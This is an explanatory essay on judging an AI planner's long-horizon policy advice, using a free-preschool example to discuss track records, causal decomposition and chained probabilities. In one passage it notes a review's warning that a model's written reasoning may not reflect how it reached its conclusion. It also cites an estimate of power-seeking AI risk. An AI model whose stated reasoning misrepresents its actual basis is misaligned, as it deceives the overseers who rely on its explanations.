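# Validating long-horizon policy recommendations when no track record can exist

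## Why a long-horizon recommendation cannot earn a track record

Many public policies, such as flood defences, pension reforms and schooling, cost money now and pay off decades later, if at all. Politicians have long taken advice on such choices from economists and civil servants, and they may soon also take it from a *planner*, an AI system that recommends policies based on their predicted effects on many people over a long time. The *horizon* of a recommendation is the time between the decision and the effect meant to justify it.

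People usually decide whether to trust an adviser by looking at how earlier advice turned out. A *track record* is a set of past recommendations or forecasts of the same kind with known results. Weather forecasters can build one in a season, but a planner with a thirty-year horizon cannot, partly because the results take so long to arrive.

Suppose a planner advises a national government to offer free preschool to every four-year-old. The planner predicts that the children will earn more at age 30 than they otherwise would have, and that higher tax revenue and lower public spending will repay the full cost within 35 years. The first children to attend will not turn 30 until 26 years after the programme opens, but the cabinet has to vote on the budget this year.

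### What the planner asserts

A recommendation to act rests on the claim that acting leads to better outcomes than not acting. Let Y(1) be the children's average earnings at 30 if the government opens the preschools, and Y(0) their average earnings at 30 if it does not. The planner claims that Y(1) − Y(0) is positive and large enough to help cover the bill. The country will live through at most one of these two futures, and nobody will ever observe the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened under the action not taken.

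The advice also contains a judgement that the difference is worth having, which is separate from predicting it. Suppose the planner scores one taxpayer's welfare with the programme minus her welfare without it, over six successive five-year periods, at −10, −5, 0, +5, +10 and +10. If every period counts equally, the total is +10 and she should favour the programme. With the same predictions, but with each period counting half as much as the one before, the total is about −11 and she should oppose it.

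The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, drew a similar line in a September 2026 report. According to The National, it holds that AI can help leaders understand the consequences of different choices but cannot decide which risks to accept. That line is hard to maintain over a long horizon because the planner must also predict future preferences. Today's four-year-olds will judge in the 2050s whether higher earnings were worth whatever was given up for them, and preschool may itself have shaped what they value by then. A poll can measure only how today's voters weigh the effects.

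### Language models as trustees

*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared language models in two roles that political theorists distinguish. A delegate votes as the people represented would vote, while a trustee votes for what the trustee judges to be good for them. The experiment used GPT-4o to write biographies of 100 invented American voters, then put fifteen policies to four models, a larger and a smaller one each from OpenAI and Anthropic. Ten of the policies were contested, such as raising immigration. Experts largely agree on the other five, such as school vaccination.

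As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it scored the voter's welfare from 0 to 100 if the policy passed and if it failed. Depending on the prompt, it gave either one short-term and one long-term score or a score for each five-year period over the next thirty years. The researchers weighted the scores and counted the option with the higher total as the vote.

On contested policies, giving heavy weight to the long term moved the votes toward the model's default, which is the answer it gives when no voter is described. Agreement with the default rose from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Agreement with the default changed most among the invented Republicans, rising from 19% to nearly 62%, while among the invented Democrats it fell from 92% to 86%. Where experts agree, the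 trustee votes mostly moved toward the experts' view, and support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini's votes, however, moved slightly away from the experts' view on average.

Fulay and colleagues read this as a trade-off between better-informed votes and more biased ones. But a single pull toward the models' defaults would also produce both results, because on the consensus policies those defaults already matched the expert view almost everywhere. The design cannot distinguish a model that reasons well about someone's next thirty years from one that restates its own opinion with welfare scores attached. The researchers acknowledge that no one could check whether the votes served the voters' interests, since the voters did not exist. Even with real voters, no one could have checked the scores for years 25 to 30 until the 2050s. Better models may not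 solve the problem, since the larger models showed wider gaps between the two roles.

Governments are being urged to use such tools anyway. The Blair Institute's report recommends simulation capabilities at the centre of government so that ministers can test a policy's probable consequences before committing to it. In *Knowledge Twins*, Mulgan (2026) proposes combining data, evidence, foresight and tacit knowledge into a shared resource for policymakers, arguing that everything a government does already rests on some stated or unstated model of cause and effect.

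The word "test" is used both for simulations that can soon be checked against what happens and for ones that can't. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* describes AI personas that help officials find blind spots in a public message before its release. The public reacts soon after each release, so officials can repeatedly compare the reaction with what the personas led them to expect. A simulation of preschool's effect on earnings in the 2050s produces similar-looking output, but nobody can compare it with actual earnings until then.

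### Four obstacles

The most obvious obstacle is that the outcomes take years to arrive. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes a grantmaking organisation's attempt to learn from old forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, which yielded little. Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast is. Few forecasters had stated how confident they were. Careful wording can prevent these faults, but forecasters must still wait for the outcomes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts questions with horizons of up to 25 years. When he published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had reached their end dates.

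Harm can build up before a policy's results arrive. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, describes a 2014 British probation reform that handed lower-risk offenders to 21 private companies and paid the companies by results. Reoffending data took two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute the results to any one provider. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefit, but ending the contracts early cost £467 million. Two years is short compared with preschool's twenty-six, yet it was already too long for anyone to intervene based on the data. Gilbert also suspects that some policymakers like long horizons because everyone responsible has moved on before the results arrive.

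Independent cases are also scarce. The preschool programme may enrol hundreds of thousands of children a year, but it adds only one case to the planner's record because the government made one decision. Other recommendations would add less than one independent case each. Advice to shrink primary classes or fund home visits to young families may rest on the same premise, that early skills raise adult earnings, and if the premise is false they fail together. As a rough guide, *n* cases whose results correlate at a level *r* carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, sixty cases are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and no number of cases is equivalent to more than ten.

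Even if the former preschoolers out-earn today's 30-year-olds in the 2050s, the reason may only be that the economy has grown. Crediting the programme requires knowing the counterfactual, which is what similar people would have earned without preschool. A randomised trial provides a comparison group for this, but a programme for every child leaves nobody to compare. A small trial held beforehand cannot fully replace that group, because it misses any *systemic effect*, an effect that arises when a whole market, institution or society reacts and is absent when few people receive the treatment. For example, if employers pay extra for an early advantage that few applicants have, they may stop paying for it once every applicant has it. Similarly, in Gilbert's case, reoffences per reoffender rose by 22%, but that rise alone does not show what would have happened without the reform.

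Finally, the world changes while the results come in. An evaluation of preschool completed in the 2050s would describe children who grew up in the 2030s and entered the labour market of the 2040s. Developers also replace their models every few months, so the adviser's completed record would belong to a model that nobody had run for decades. A statistic that agencies measure reliably when a forecaster makes a prediction may also, as Open Philanthropy notes, have no reliable source on the due date.

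### How long a record would take

Suppose delay were the only obstacle, and every case were independent and clearly a success or a failure. Let the planner's true failure rate be *p*. The chance that *n* recommendations all succeed is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

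Doctors use this shortcut for complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for samples of more than 30.

To show a failure rate below 5%, the planner needs 3/0.05 = 60 resolved recommendations with no failures. If each takes 30 years and ten run in parallel, that requires six rounds, or 180 years. After the first round, with ten successes out of ten, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is still 26%. One failure raises the requirement from about 60 cases to 93, and the wait to roughly 280 years. A government could launch all 60 at once and have its answer in 30 years, but it would have to act on 60 untested recommendations before learning whether to trust the planner.

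Even these figures are too favorable to the planner. The rule requires independent events with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a business statistics textbook, points out. Events that rest on shared premises are not independent, and the probability changes as the world and the planner change.

The opposite objection is that the calculation is too strict, because it ignores everything known about the planner except the count of successes. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that when no failure has occurred, the analyst should put all available information into a prior, a probability distribution held before the data arrive, rather than fall back on an upper bound in order to seem conservative. The paper adds that supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting advice. After ten successes and no failures, a prior that treats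 every failure rate as equally likely gives an expected failure rate of 8.3%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice, gives 4.5%. The objection is sound, but it does not make the track record adequate evidence. With ten cases the estimate depends heavily on the prior, and with none it depends entirely on the prior, so the result depends on what other information about the planner belongs there.

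### What is left without a record

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of them (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He thinks the track record may be the best of these.

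Goldman's explanation of why track records work also shows why they fail here. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can check by looking up. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have some expertise, and a layperson can recognize this. The planner's claim can be only partly checked in this way. In the 2050s anyone can look up what the preschoolers earn, but not what they would have earned without preschool. In Goldman's other example, the repair of broken machines, a layperson can see that treated machines recover faster than untreated ones, but there is no untreated copy of a country to compare it with.

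The lack of a track record also weakens other items on the list. Third-party appraisals rely heavily on track records because, in Goldman's account, we first trust a few experts with verified records and then extend that trust to the people they train and rate. If nobody has a verified record on thirty-year policy effects, we have no such experts to start from.

Agreement has its own condition. When a second expert joins the first in believing a hypothesis H, the evidence for H grows by the factor

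P(second believes H | first believes H, and H is true) / P(second believes H | first believes H, and H is false).

If the second expert follows the first equally often whether H is true or false, the factor is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence about H, no matter how many experts follow the first in this way. Agreement among several language models trained on much the same text could add almost no evidence.

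Evidence about interests is easier to get. Goldman cites studies of new cancer drugs, which reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time when nonprofit organisations paid for them and 5% when drug companies did. AI planners will have sellers too. *Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir* (Geoghegan, Bulman and Ramalho da Silva) cites unnamed insiders who say that the Blair Institute, whose call for AI in government appears above, has been developing decision tools that it hopes to sell to governments. The institute declined to comment. Checking for conflicts of interest can give a reason to discount advice, but it can't show that the adviser is skilled.

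A layperson who cannot judge an expert's premises can still notice which side answers objections, and Goldman counts this as indirect evidence of expertise. He warns that quick and smooth replies are weak evidence, since coached witnesses can give them too. Language models are fluent on nearly any subject, so their smoothness is almost no evidence of expertise. Some philosophers doubt that such indirect evidence helps laypeople much, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up Goldman's problem altogether.

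A government judging an AI planner has options that Goldman's layperson lacks. It can rerun the planner on a changed question, set it thousands of short tasks, give it the evidence available in 1970, or hire people to attack its reasoning. *Evaluating expertise*, a forum post on judging experts, distinguishes "black box" assessment, which looks only at past accuracy, from "clear box" assessment, which looks at the properties that make an expert accurate and can be done without a track record.

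Some of these checks, such as *calibration*, produce real scores. A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. (Goldman uses the word differently, for rating an expert against one's own opinions.) Calibration distinguishes a forecaster who claims 90% confidence but is right half the time from one who is right equally often but claims only 50%. Good calibration can also take little skill, since anyone who gives fair coins a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated. Researchers can measure an AI system's calibration on questions that resolve within months.

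Such questions are not about preschool, so to count a good score on them in the planner's favour, the cabinet must assume that whatever makes the planner accurate over three months also works over twenty-six years. This is an *extrapolation assumption*, which lets a result about something checked count as evidence about something unchecked. Every substitute for a track record needs one, whether the checked thing is a single step in the causal chain from preschool to earnings, an early test score, a reconstructed past decision or a small first stage of the programme. The check itself is often easy, but how strongly it supports the long-run claim depends on the evidence for the assumption and on where the assumption fails.

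## Splitting a recommendation into causal claims that can be checked one by one

Nobody will know before the 2060s whether free preschool has repaid its cost within 35 years. But the claim that it will depends on smaller claims, some of which could be shown to be false much sooner. One is that free places will increase attendance. A survey could establish before the cabinet votes whether most four-year-olds already attend preschool at their parents' expense, in which case free places will mainly change who pays.

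A *causal link* is one step in the chain from policy to final outcome, stated so that it can be true or false on its own. Listing the links splits a claim that nobody can check in time into several smaller ones, a few of which can be checked now. Confirming those few supports the long-run claim only if the list omits nothing important and the unchecked links also hold.

### From the outcome back to the policy

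The analyst first states the final outcome precisely enough that people can later agree on whether it happened. "Preschool pays for itself" doesn't specify the period or which costs count. The planner has already specified a period of 35 years and the full cost.

The analyst next draws a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A changes B, working backwards from the outcome. Tax revenue rises if earnings rise, earnings rise if more pupils finish school, and so on down to the preschool place. Working backwards leaves out the policy's many effects that don't lead to the outcome. It also helps the analyst find other routes to the outcome. A free place may let a parent work longer hours, which raises tax revenue within a year whatever the child learns. If one link fails, the outcome may still occur through a route that doesn't include it.

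It is unclear whether working backwards is best. In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts in the opposite order, starting with the nearest date. They expect that starting with the furthest date would have produced quite different answers, but they don't know whether those would have been better.

The analyst then words each link so that evidence could disprove it. "Preschool helps children do well at school" is hard to disprove because it names no group, amount or date. The amount should come from the cost-benefit calculation. If the programme breaks even only when preschool raises school-entry scores by a certain margin, the link should state that margin. Each link should also cover only one causal step. The link about earnings, for example, covers the effect of finishing school on a person's pay, whether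 or not preschool was the reason that person finished.

A precisely worded claim can still fail to test the idea behind it. When McCaslin and colleagues turned experts' ideas into forecasting questions, they looked for cases in which the answer would be yes although the expert's idea was wrong, or no although it was right. With preschool, for example, scores at school entry could rise because staff had drilled the children on the test.

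For every link, the analyst also names the observation that would refute it and the date when that observation could arrive. An analyst who can't name one has either worded the link badly or found a part of the recommendation that rests on trust. The last step is to sort the links into four classes:

- Observable now: existing records or a quick survey could refute the link before the decision.
- Testable by experiment within a few years: a trial could refute it if the government is willing to wait or to start small.
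- Supported only by past analogies: a new test would take too long, but researchers have observed a similar link in another place or period.
- Untestable before acting: the link concerns something that only the policy itself, or the distant future, can bring about.

When parts of a link fall into different classes, the analyst should split the link where possible and otherwise put it in the class of its hardest part.

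### Seven links for preschool

The thresholds below are invented for illustration. A real planner would have to derive them from its own estimate of costs and benefits.

| Link | Wording that could fail | Refuting observation | When it could arrive | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Places go to children who would otherwise have had less | At least half the places go to children who would otherwise attend no preschool | Most parents who want a place already pay for a similar one | Within months | Observable now |
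| 2. Skills at school entry rise | A place raises school-entry scores by at least 0.2 standard deviations | Winners and losers of a lottery for places score alike | 1 to 2 years after a trial starts | Testable by experiment within a few years |
| 3. The gain lasts to adolescence | The children are still ahead at 7, 11 and 14 | The two groups score alike at any of those ages | 3 to 10 years after a trial starts | Supported only by past analogies |
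| 4. More pupils finish school | A lead of this size at 14 raises the share who finish by at least 3 percentage points | Pupils with the lead drop out as often as similar pupils without it | About 14 years | Supported only by past analogies |
| 5. Earnings rise | Finishing school raises pay at age 30 by at least 10% | People who finish earn no more than similar people who left early | 26 years | Supported only by past analogies |
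| 6. Wages hold when whole cohorts gain | At least three-quarters of that 10% survives once whole cohorts have the extra schooling | The pay advantage shrinks as these cohorts start work | The 2040s and 2050s | Untestable before acting |
| 7. Extra tax exceeds cost | Extra revenue and lower spending exceed the full cost within 35 years | Public accounts show a shortfall against the estimated path without preschool | 35 years | Untestable before acting |

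One of the seven links is observable now, and another is testable within a few years. The other five depend on analogy or on events that nobody can observe before the vote.

Several of these placements are arguable. A trial could refute link 3 within three years, if the children's lead has gone by age 7, but it could not confirm the link for another seven years. The link therefore belongs with the analogies. An early refutation would still be useful to a government that has started a trial, so the column of dates should also include the date by which the trial could refute the link.

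There is older evidence for link 5. When a country raises its school-leaving age, researchers can compare people born just too early to be affected with people born just late enough. Using such a comparison for preschool assumes that employers in the 2050s will value a completed education about as much as employers did at the time.

Many countries have expanded secondary schooling before, so link 6 could move into the same class if an economist can name an expansion of similar size and explain why employers would react the same way this time. Without such a case, the link stays at the bottom because it concerns a systemic effect, which a small trial would miss. Link 7 is partly checkable, since existing preschools show roughly what a place costs, but it also depends on tax rates in the 2050s, which no parliament has set yet.

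### Which link to check first

Checking takes money and time, so the cabinet needs to decide which links to check first. The obvious choice is the link whose answer would change the final judgement most, and McCaslin and colleagues developed a way to measure this. They studied the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, another question nobody can settle in time to be useful. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records on short-run questions. Each interviewee named earlier events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate. A *conditional tree* arranges such events by date, with branches for whether each event happens and an updated probability of the final outcome at the end of each path.

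The researchers turned the interviews into 75 questions with clear rules for deciding the answer. For a given question, a forecaster states the probability of the final outcome U, the probability that the earlier event *c* happens, and the probability of U if it does. The value of information (VOI) is the average change in the forecaster's belief about U, weighted by how likely each answer is:

VOI = P(*c*) · D(P(U | *c*), P(U)) + P(not *c*) · D(P(U | not *c*), P(U))

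Here D(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. Learning U itself would give the maximum VOI, −P(U) ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) ln(1 − P(U)). Dividing VOI by this maximum gives the share of the uncertainty about U that the answer would remove on average.

Suppose the cabinet's advisers think there is a 30% chance that preschool repays its cost, and give these estimates for four of the links:

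| Link | Chance it holds | Chance of repayment if it holds | Chance of repayment if it fails | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Places reach children who would have had less | 75% | 38% | 6% | 9% |
| 2. Skills at school entry rise | 95% | 31% | 11% | 1% |
| 3. The gain lasts to adolescence | 50% | 50% | 10% | 17% |
| 6. Wages hold | 60% | 45% | 7.5% | 15% |

If link 2 failed, the damage would be nearly as great as if link 3 failed. But finding out whether link 3 holds is worth almost twenty times as much as finding out whether link 2 does, because the advisers are already confident about link 2 and have no idea about link 3. A trial that measured only school-entry scores would therefore be poor value for money, however well it was run.

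The measure doesn't account for the cost of a check or the time it takes. Checking link 1 is worth about half as much as checking link 3, but a survey could settle most of it before the budget vote, so it should come first. A careful review of older studies on link 3 should come second. Checking link 6 would be nearly as valuable as checking link 3, but it can't be done in advance, however much is spent. The percentages are also upper limits, because they assume that a check reveals the truth about a link, while a real survey or trial gives only evidence.

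McCaslin and colleagues tested whether their interviews had produced better questions than people were already asking. Eight superforecasters rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). The advantage was larger for answers due between 2050 and 2070, but not statistically significant.

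Even so, the best question would have removed only 6.3% of the uncertainty on average, compared with 0.28% for the best one from the platforms. With eight raters, one rater with a strong opinion could push a question to the top, and every question had at least one rater who learned little or nothing from it. The scores also reflect how much people expect to change their minds. We won't know whether they will, or whether they would be right to, until the events happen.

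The links in a conditional tree don't have to be causal, because McCaslin and colleagues asked for any informative event. A rise in applications to teacher-training colleges might be a good sign for preschool without causing anyone to earn more. Such signs can help a cabinet decide how much to believe a recommendation, but they don't belong in the causal graph.

The cabinet also has to decide who supplies the estimates. Using the planner would be the simplest option, but *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason against asking it directly. The paper defines a crux as a question on which a model's repeated forecasts of the same event disagree, and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. Reber and colleagues asked models to name the cruxes in advance, then ran the forecasts many times and compared pairs of runs to see where they differed.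 The events were 59 college basketball games and 15 questions from Metaculus.

The cruxes that the models named in advance matched the real ones less often than a random shuffle of the same items would have. For a possible bankruptcy of the airline Frontier, a model named the company's cash and borrowing capacity, but a crux among its actual forecasts was a credit-risk score computed from the accounts. The model had to name cruxes for the Metaculus questions without the web searches used for the forecasts, which might explain a mismatch. In the basketball experiment, though, it had every scouting report used for the forecasts. One prompt was about where "reasonable analysts" would disagree, which is slightly different from where the model's own forecasts would, and this may account for part of the gap.

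Taking the cruxes from a single forecast worked better but still missed many. Reber and colleagues conclude that high-stakes decisions need many runs. The cabinet could have the planner assess the preschool recommendation repeatedly from scratch and record which links change between runs. But if every run assumes that wages will hold, the comparison will not flag link 6.

People have trouble with this too. McCaslin and colleagues needed to shorten their list of 75 questions before showing it to busy experts, so they asked colleagues who knew those experts' views well to guess which questions the experts would find informative. The guesses were poor. For 2030, the experts gave their second-highest rating to a question that the researchers had drawn at random from the bottom half of the list. It seems safer to collect estimates from several people with different views, and to ask them for the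 probabilities in the table above rather than which link seems important.

### Whether splitting improves the estimate

Splitting a recommendation lets outsiders test parts of the claim. It might also make the planner's estimate more accurate before anyone has tested anything. Psychologists have studied this in people for fifty years. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, suggested that people give more accurate answers when they supply the parts and a computer combines them than when they do both in their heads.

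Later work found limits to splitting estimates into parts. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, had 280 volunteers estimate ten quantities, either directly or by estimating parts that multiply to the answer. They scored each estimate by how many times too large or too small it was. Splitting helped on five of the six questions with answers in the millions or more. For annual car accidents in the United States, direct guesses were off by a factor of 93 and split estimates by a factor of 1.9. But splitting hurt on three of the four questions with small answers. For annual immigration from Argentina, it raised the typical error from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47.

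MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting helps when the answer is a very large and uncertain number and the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Errors in the parts should also not all be in the same direction. The parts of the immigration question were not easier to estimate, since people disagreed about each part as much as about the answer.

The preschool recommendation meets these conditions only in part. Its net return over 35 years is in the billions and very uncertain, so a direct guess would probably be inaccurate. But link 6 looks no easier to estimate than the whole. MacGregor and Armstrong propose a pretest that would suit this case, in which about twenty people estimate both the total and the parts, and the direct estimate is used if they disagree less about the total. A finance ministry could do this with twenty economists in a few weeks.

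Results for language models are mixed. One of the prompts in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) told a model to break a forecast into key events, estimate each and combine them. In the first experiment, no prompt significantly beat a plain control, and prompts that called for Bayesian reasoning did worse. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) found that working through subquestions improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better.

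The two results are compatible. A prompt that only reorganizes a model's reasoning gives it no new information, while Bosse and colleagues describe their subquestions as additional research effort. The gain may therefore come from the extra searching rather than the splitting. Their questions also resolved within about ten weeks of the research.

The experiment in *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) best separates the two explanations. The researchers collected the evidence for each question once and gave it to two methods. In the single-step method, a model read all the evidence and produced a forecast. In the LEAP method, the model judged how strongly each piece of evidence supported each possible answer, without seeing the other pieces. A fixed formula then combined these judgements with a starting estimate, or prior. Armstrong and colleagues suggested this division of labour in 1975,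 with a person in the model's place.

LEAP scored higher than the single-step method on the main accuracy measure with all five models tested, by between 3.6 and 18.1 points out of 100. In a smaller test, it still led, 73 to 67, when the single-step method received the same prior and about the same amount of computing, so extra computing does not explain the whole gain. But without the prior, LEAP did slightly worse than the single-step method.

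LEAP's advantage also grew with the horizon, from 6.8 points at 7 days to 11.9 points at 60 days. This is the most encouraging result for a long-horizon planner, but the evidence is thin because it comes from a subset of 60 tasks split across three horizons, or about twenty per horizon. Chen and colleagues attribute the growth to how the two methods handle increasingly indirect evidence: the single-step method keeps committing firmly to one answer, while LEAP spreads its confidence across several. A planner that becomes suitably unsure about the 2050s is better than one that doesn't, but the cabinet still has to decide. The preschool claim's horizon is also at least 150 times longer than 60 days, and Chen and colleagues leave longer horizons to future work.

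LEAP also divides a forecast by piece of evidence, while the preschool table divides it by causal step. None of these experiments had a model estimate a chain like the one from preschool to tax revenue, so they offer little reason to think that listing the seven links makes the planner's final number more accurate. Listing the links is useful because people other than the planner can then test some of them.

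### Unearned credit for the hard links

Suppose the survey and the trial confirm links 1 and 2, and the minister announces that independent researchers have verified the planner's analysis. Voters may then believe more firmly in links 3 to 7 as well, although nobody has tested them. According to this objection, splitting a recommendation is worse than useless because the easy successes make the untested links look sound.

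The advisers' estimates imply that confirming link 2 raises the chance of repayment from 30% to 31%, and confirming link 1 raises it to 38%. Any greater confidence must rest on something other than these estimates, presumably the assumption that a planner who was right about these links will be right about the others.

Getting the easy links right is weak evidence that a planner will get the hard ones right. If a good planner gets link 1 right 95% of the time and a bad one 85% of the time, a correct answer multiplies the odds that the planner is good by only 1.12, while a wrong answer cuts those odds to a third. Easy links are therefore more useful for catching bad planners than for identifying good ones. The hard links also require different knowledge. A planner could understand childcare surveys perfectly and know nothing about how employers respond when a whole generation stays in school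 longer.

Defenders of the procedure can reply that the table prevents this mistake because it keeps the five weaker rows in plain view. The minister could call the whole recommendation "evidence-based" before it was split, but now any journalist can ask what supports link 6. The little evidence on confidence also supports the defenders. In MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment, people who split the problem expected 33% of their answers to be close to the truth, and 9% were. Those who guessed directly expected 39%, and 11% were, so splitting made people slightly less overconfident. However, none of the volunteers had just heard that two of their estimates were correct, which is the situation that worries the objector.

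The reply works only if people read the rows instead of counting them. A ministry could divide link 2 into eight skills, from vocabulary to counting, and report that nine of fourteen links had passed. The better figure to publish is the share of uncertainty that the finished checks have removed, alongside the share that comes from links still open.

The planner may not have reached its recommendation through the links it lists. In their review of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn that a model's conclusion may not follow from its written steps even when the steps look coherent, and that this is hard to notice before the outcome is known. This hardly matters for links 1 and 2, because a survey or a trial can test them however the planner reasoned. It matters more for links 6 and 7, where the cabinet has to rely on the planner's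 judgement.

The reply is weakest for causal links that the table omits. McCaslin and colleagues noticed that their interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events over duller, more probable ones, and an analyst drawing a causal graph may do the same. For example, none of the seven links for preschool covers the mundane question of where the staff come from. If the new preschools hire teachers away from primary schools, children could lose at age seven some of what they gained at four. A small trial would not reveal this problem, because it would hire too few teachers to noticeably affect any primary school.

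## Putting the checked claims back together

A cabinet could find each of the seven preschool links believable on its own and still be wrong to expect repayment. The argument needs all seven to hold, which is less likely than any single link holding.

Suppose the planner estimates how likely each link is, assuming that all the earlier ones hold:

| Link | Chance it holds if the earlier links hold | Chance that every link so far holds |
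|---|---|---|
| 1. Places reach children who would have had less | 95% | 95% |
| 2. Skills at school entry rise | 90% | 86% |
| 3. The gain lasts to adolescence | 50% | 43% |
| 4. More pupils finish school | 80% | 34% |
| 5. Earnings rise | 80% | 27% |
| 6. Wages hold when whole cohorts gain | 70% | 19% |
| 7. Extra tax exceeds cost | 80% | 15% |

The last column follows from the chain rule of probability, in which the bar means "given":

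P(L₁ and … and L₇) = P(L₁) · P(L₂ | L₁) · P(L₃ | L₁, L₂) · … · P(L₇ | L₁, …, L₆)

Each link has at least an even chance of holding, but the chance that all seven hold is only 15%. For the whole chain to have an even chance, each link would need a chance of about 91%. Even if a survey and a trial confirmed links 1 and 2 with certainty, the chance that all seven hold would rise only to 18%.

### When multiplying gives too low a number

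The 15% is the chance that preschool repays its cost by the listed route. It could also repay its cost another way, for example if parents work longer hours. The planner gives the first six links a 19% chance of all holding. If preschool has a 10% chance of repaying its cost in the other 81% of cases, its total chance of doing so rises to 0.15 + 0.81 × 0.10, or about 23%.

The product is also wrong if the planner ignored the word "given". Suppose it took its 80% for link 4 and its 80% for link 5 from separate reviews, but both links depend on the same premise and either both hold or both fail. Once link 4 holds, link 5 is certain, and the product should be 19%. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* describes a paediatrician who made this mistake when calculating the chance of two crib deaths in one family. He multiplied 1 in 8,500 by itself and got 1 in 73 million, although such deaths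 tend to run in families. Dependence can also lower the product. If many more pupils finish school, employers have more of them to choose from, so success at link 4 makes link 6 less likely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks people make these errors so reliably that they should give up the method. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* makes his case with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that Trump had to pass six stages and had at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%. People who have watched a candidate pass four stages think differently about that candidate, and they find it hard to imagine this change in advance.

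Arbital adds that people tend to choose middling probabilities, so a sceptic can lower any overall probability by listing more stages. Yudkowsky calls the approach "a doomed methodology". For example, seven stages at 80% each give an overall probability of 21%. If the sceptic splits every stage in two and people still say 80% each time, it falls to 4%.

The chain rule is a theorem, however, so a wrong answer means that someone has supplied a wrong number or ignored other routes. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) makes roughly this reply to Yudkowsky, who had attacked Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, will work. Kaufman said that he knew of only one serious route to revival and that his figures were conditional on the earlier steps, though he conceded that it is hard to reason as if those steps had happened. He also said that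 people often estimate how many customers will buy something by multiplying the rates at each step, and that this works much better than guessing the total. That comparison doesn't help the planner much, because a business can watch its customers at every step and correct its numbers.

Carlsmith (2022), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses the method more carefully. Carlsmith gave six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He treated the product as a lower bound and said he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios outside the premises. He also rewrote the argument with three premises and got about 5% again. This was a weak check because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent. He also warned that a short list can hide how many things have to happen. Low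 and high inputs gave answers ranging from about 1% to 40%. By May 2022, his own estimate had risen above 10%.

The cabinet can make a similar comparison. Its advisers directly estimated a 30% chance of repayment, but their figures for links 1, 2, 3 and 6 multiply to only 21%, even if the other three links are certain. They must therefore believe either that each link is more likely to hold when the others do or that preschool often repays by other routes, and the cabinet should ask which. Other routes need the same scrutiny as links because, as the forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests, listing many unlikely routes can make an estimate too high. Ten independent extra routes with a 5% chance each would give a 40% chance that at least one works.

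### How errors in size combine

A link can hold and still be weaker than the planner predicted. Suppose the planner calculates the earnings gain per place by multiplying five numbers:

- the share of places that go to children who would otherwise have had less
- the rise in their scores at school entry
- the fraction of that rise that lasts
- the extra pay that a lasting rise brings
- the fraction of that extra pay that survives when whole cohorts gain

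For small errors, the relative error of a product is roughly the sum of the relative errors of its factors. If each of five factors has a typical error of 30% and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error of the product is √5 × 30%, or about 67%. If the errors are perfectly correlated, none of them cancel, and the typical error of the product is 5 × 30%, or 150%. With a correlation of *r* between every pair, the typical error is 30% × √(5 + 20*r*), which is already about 116% at *r* = 0.5.

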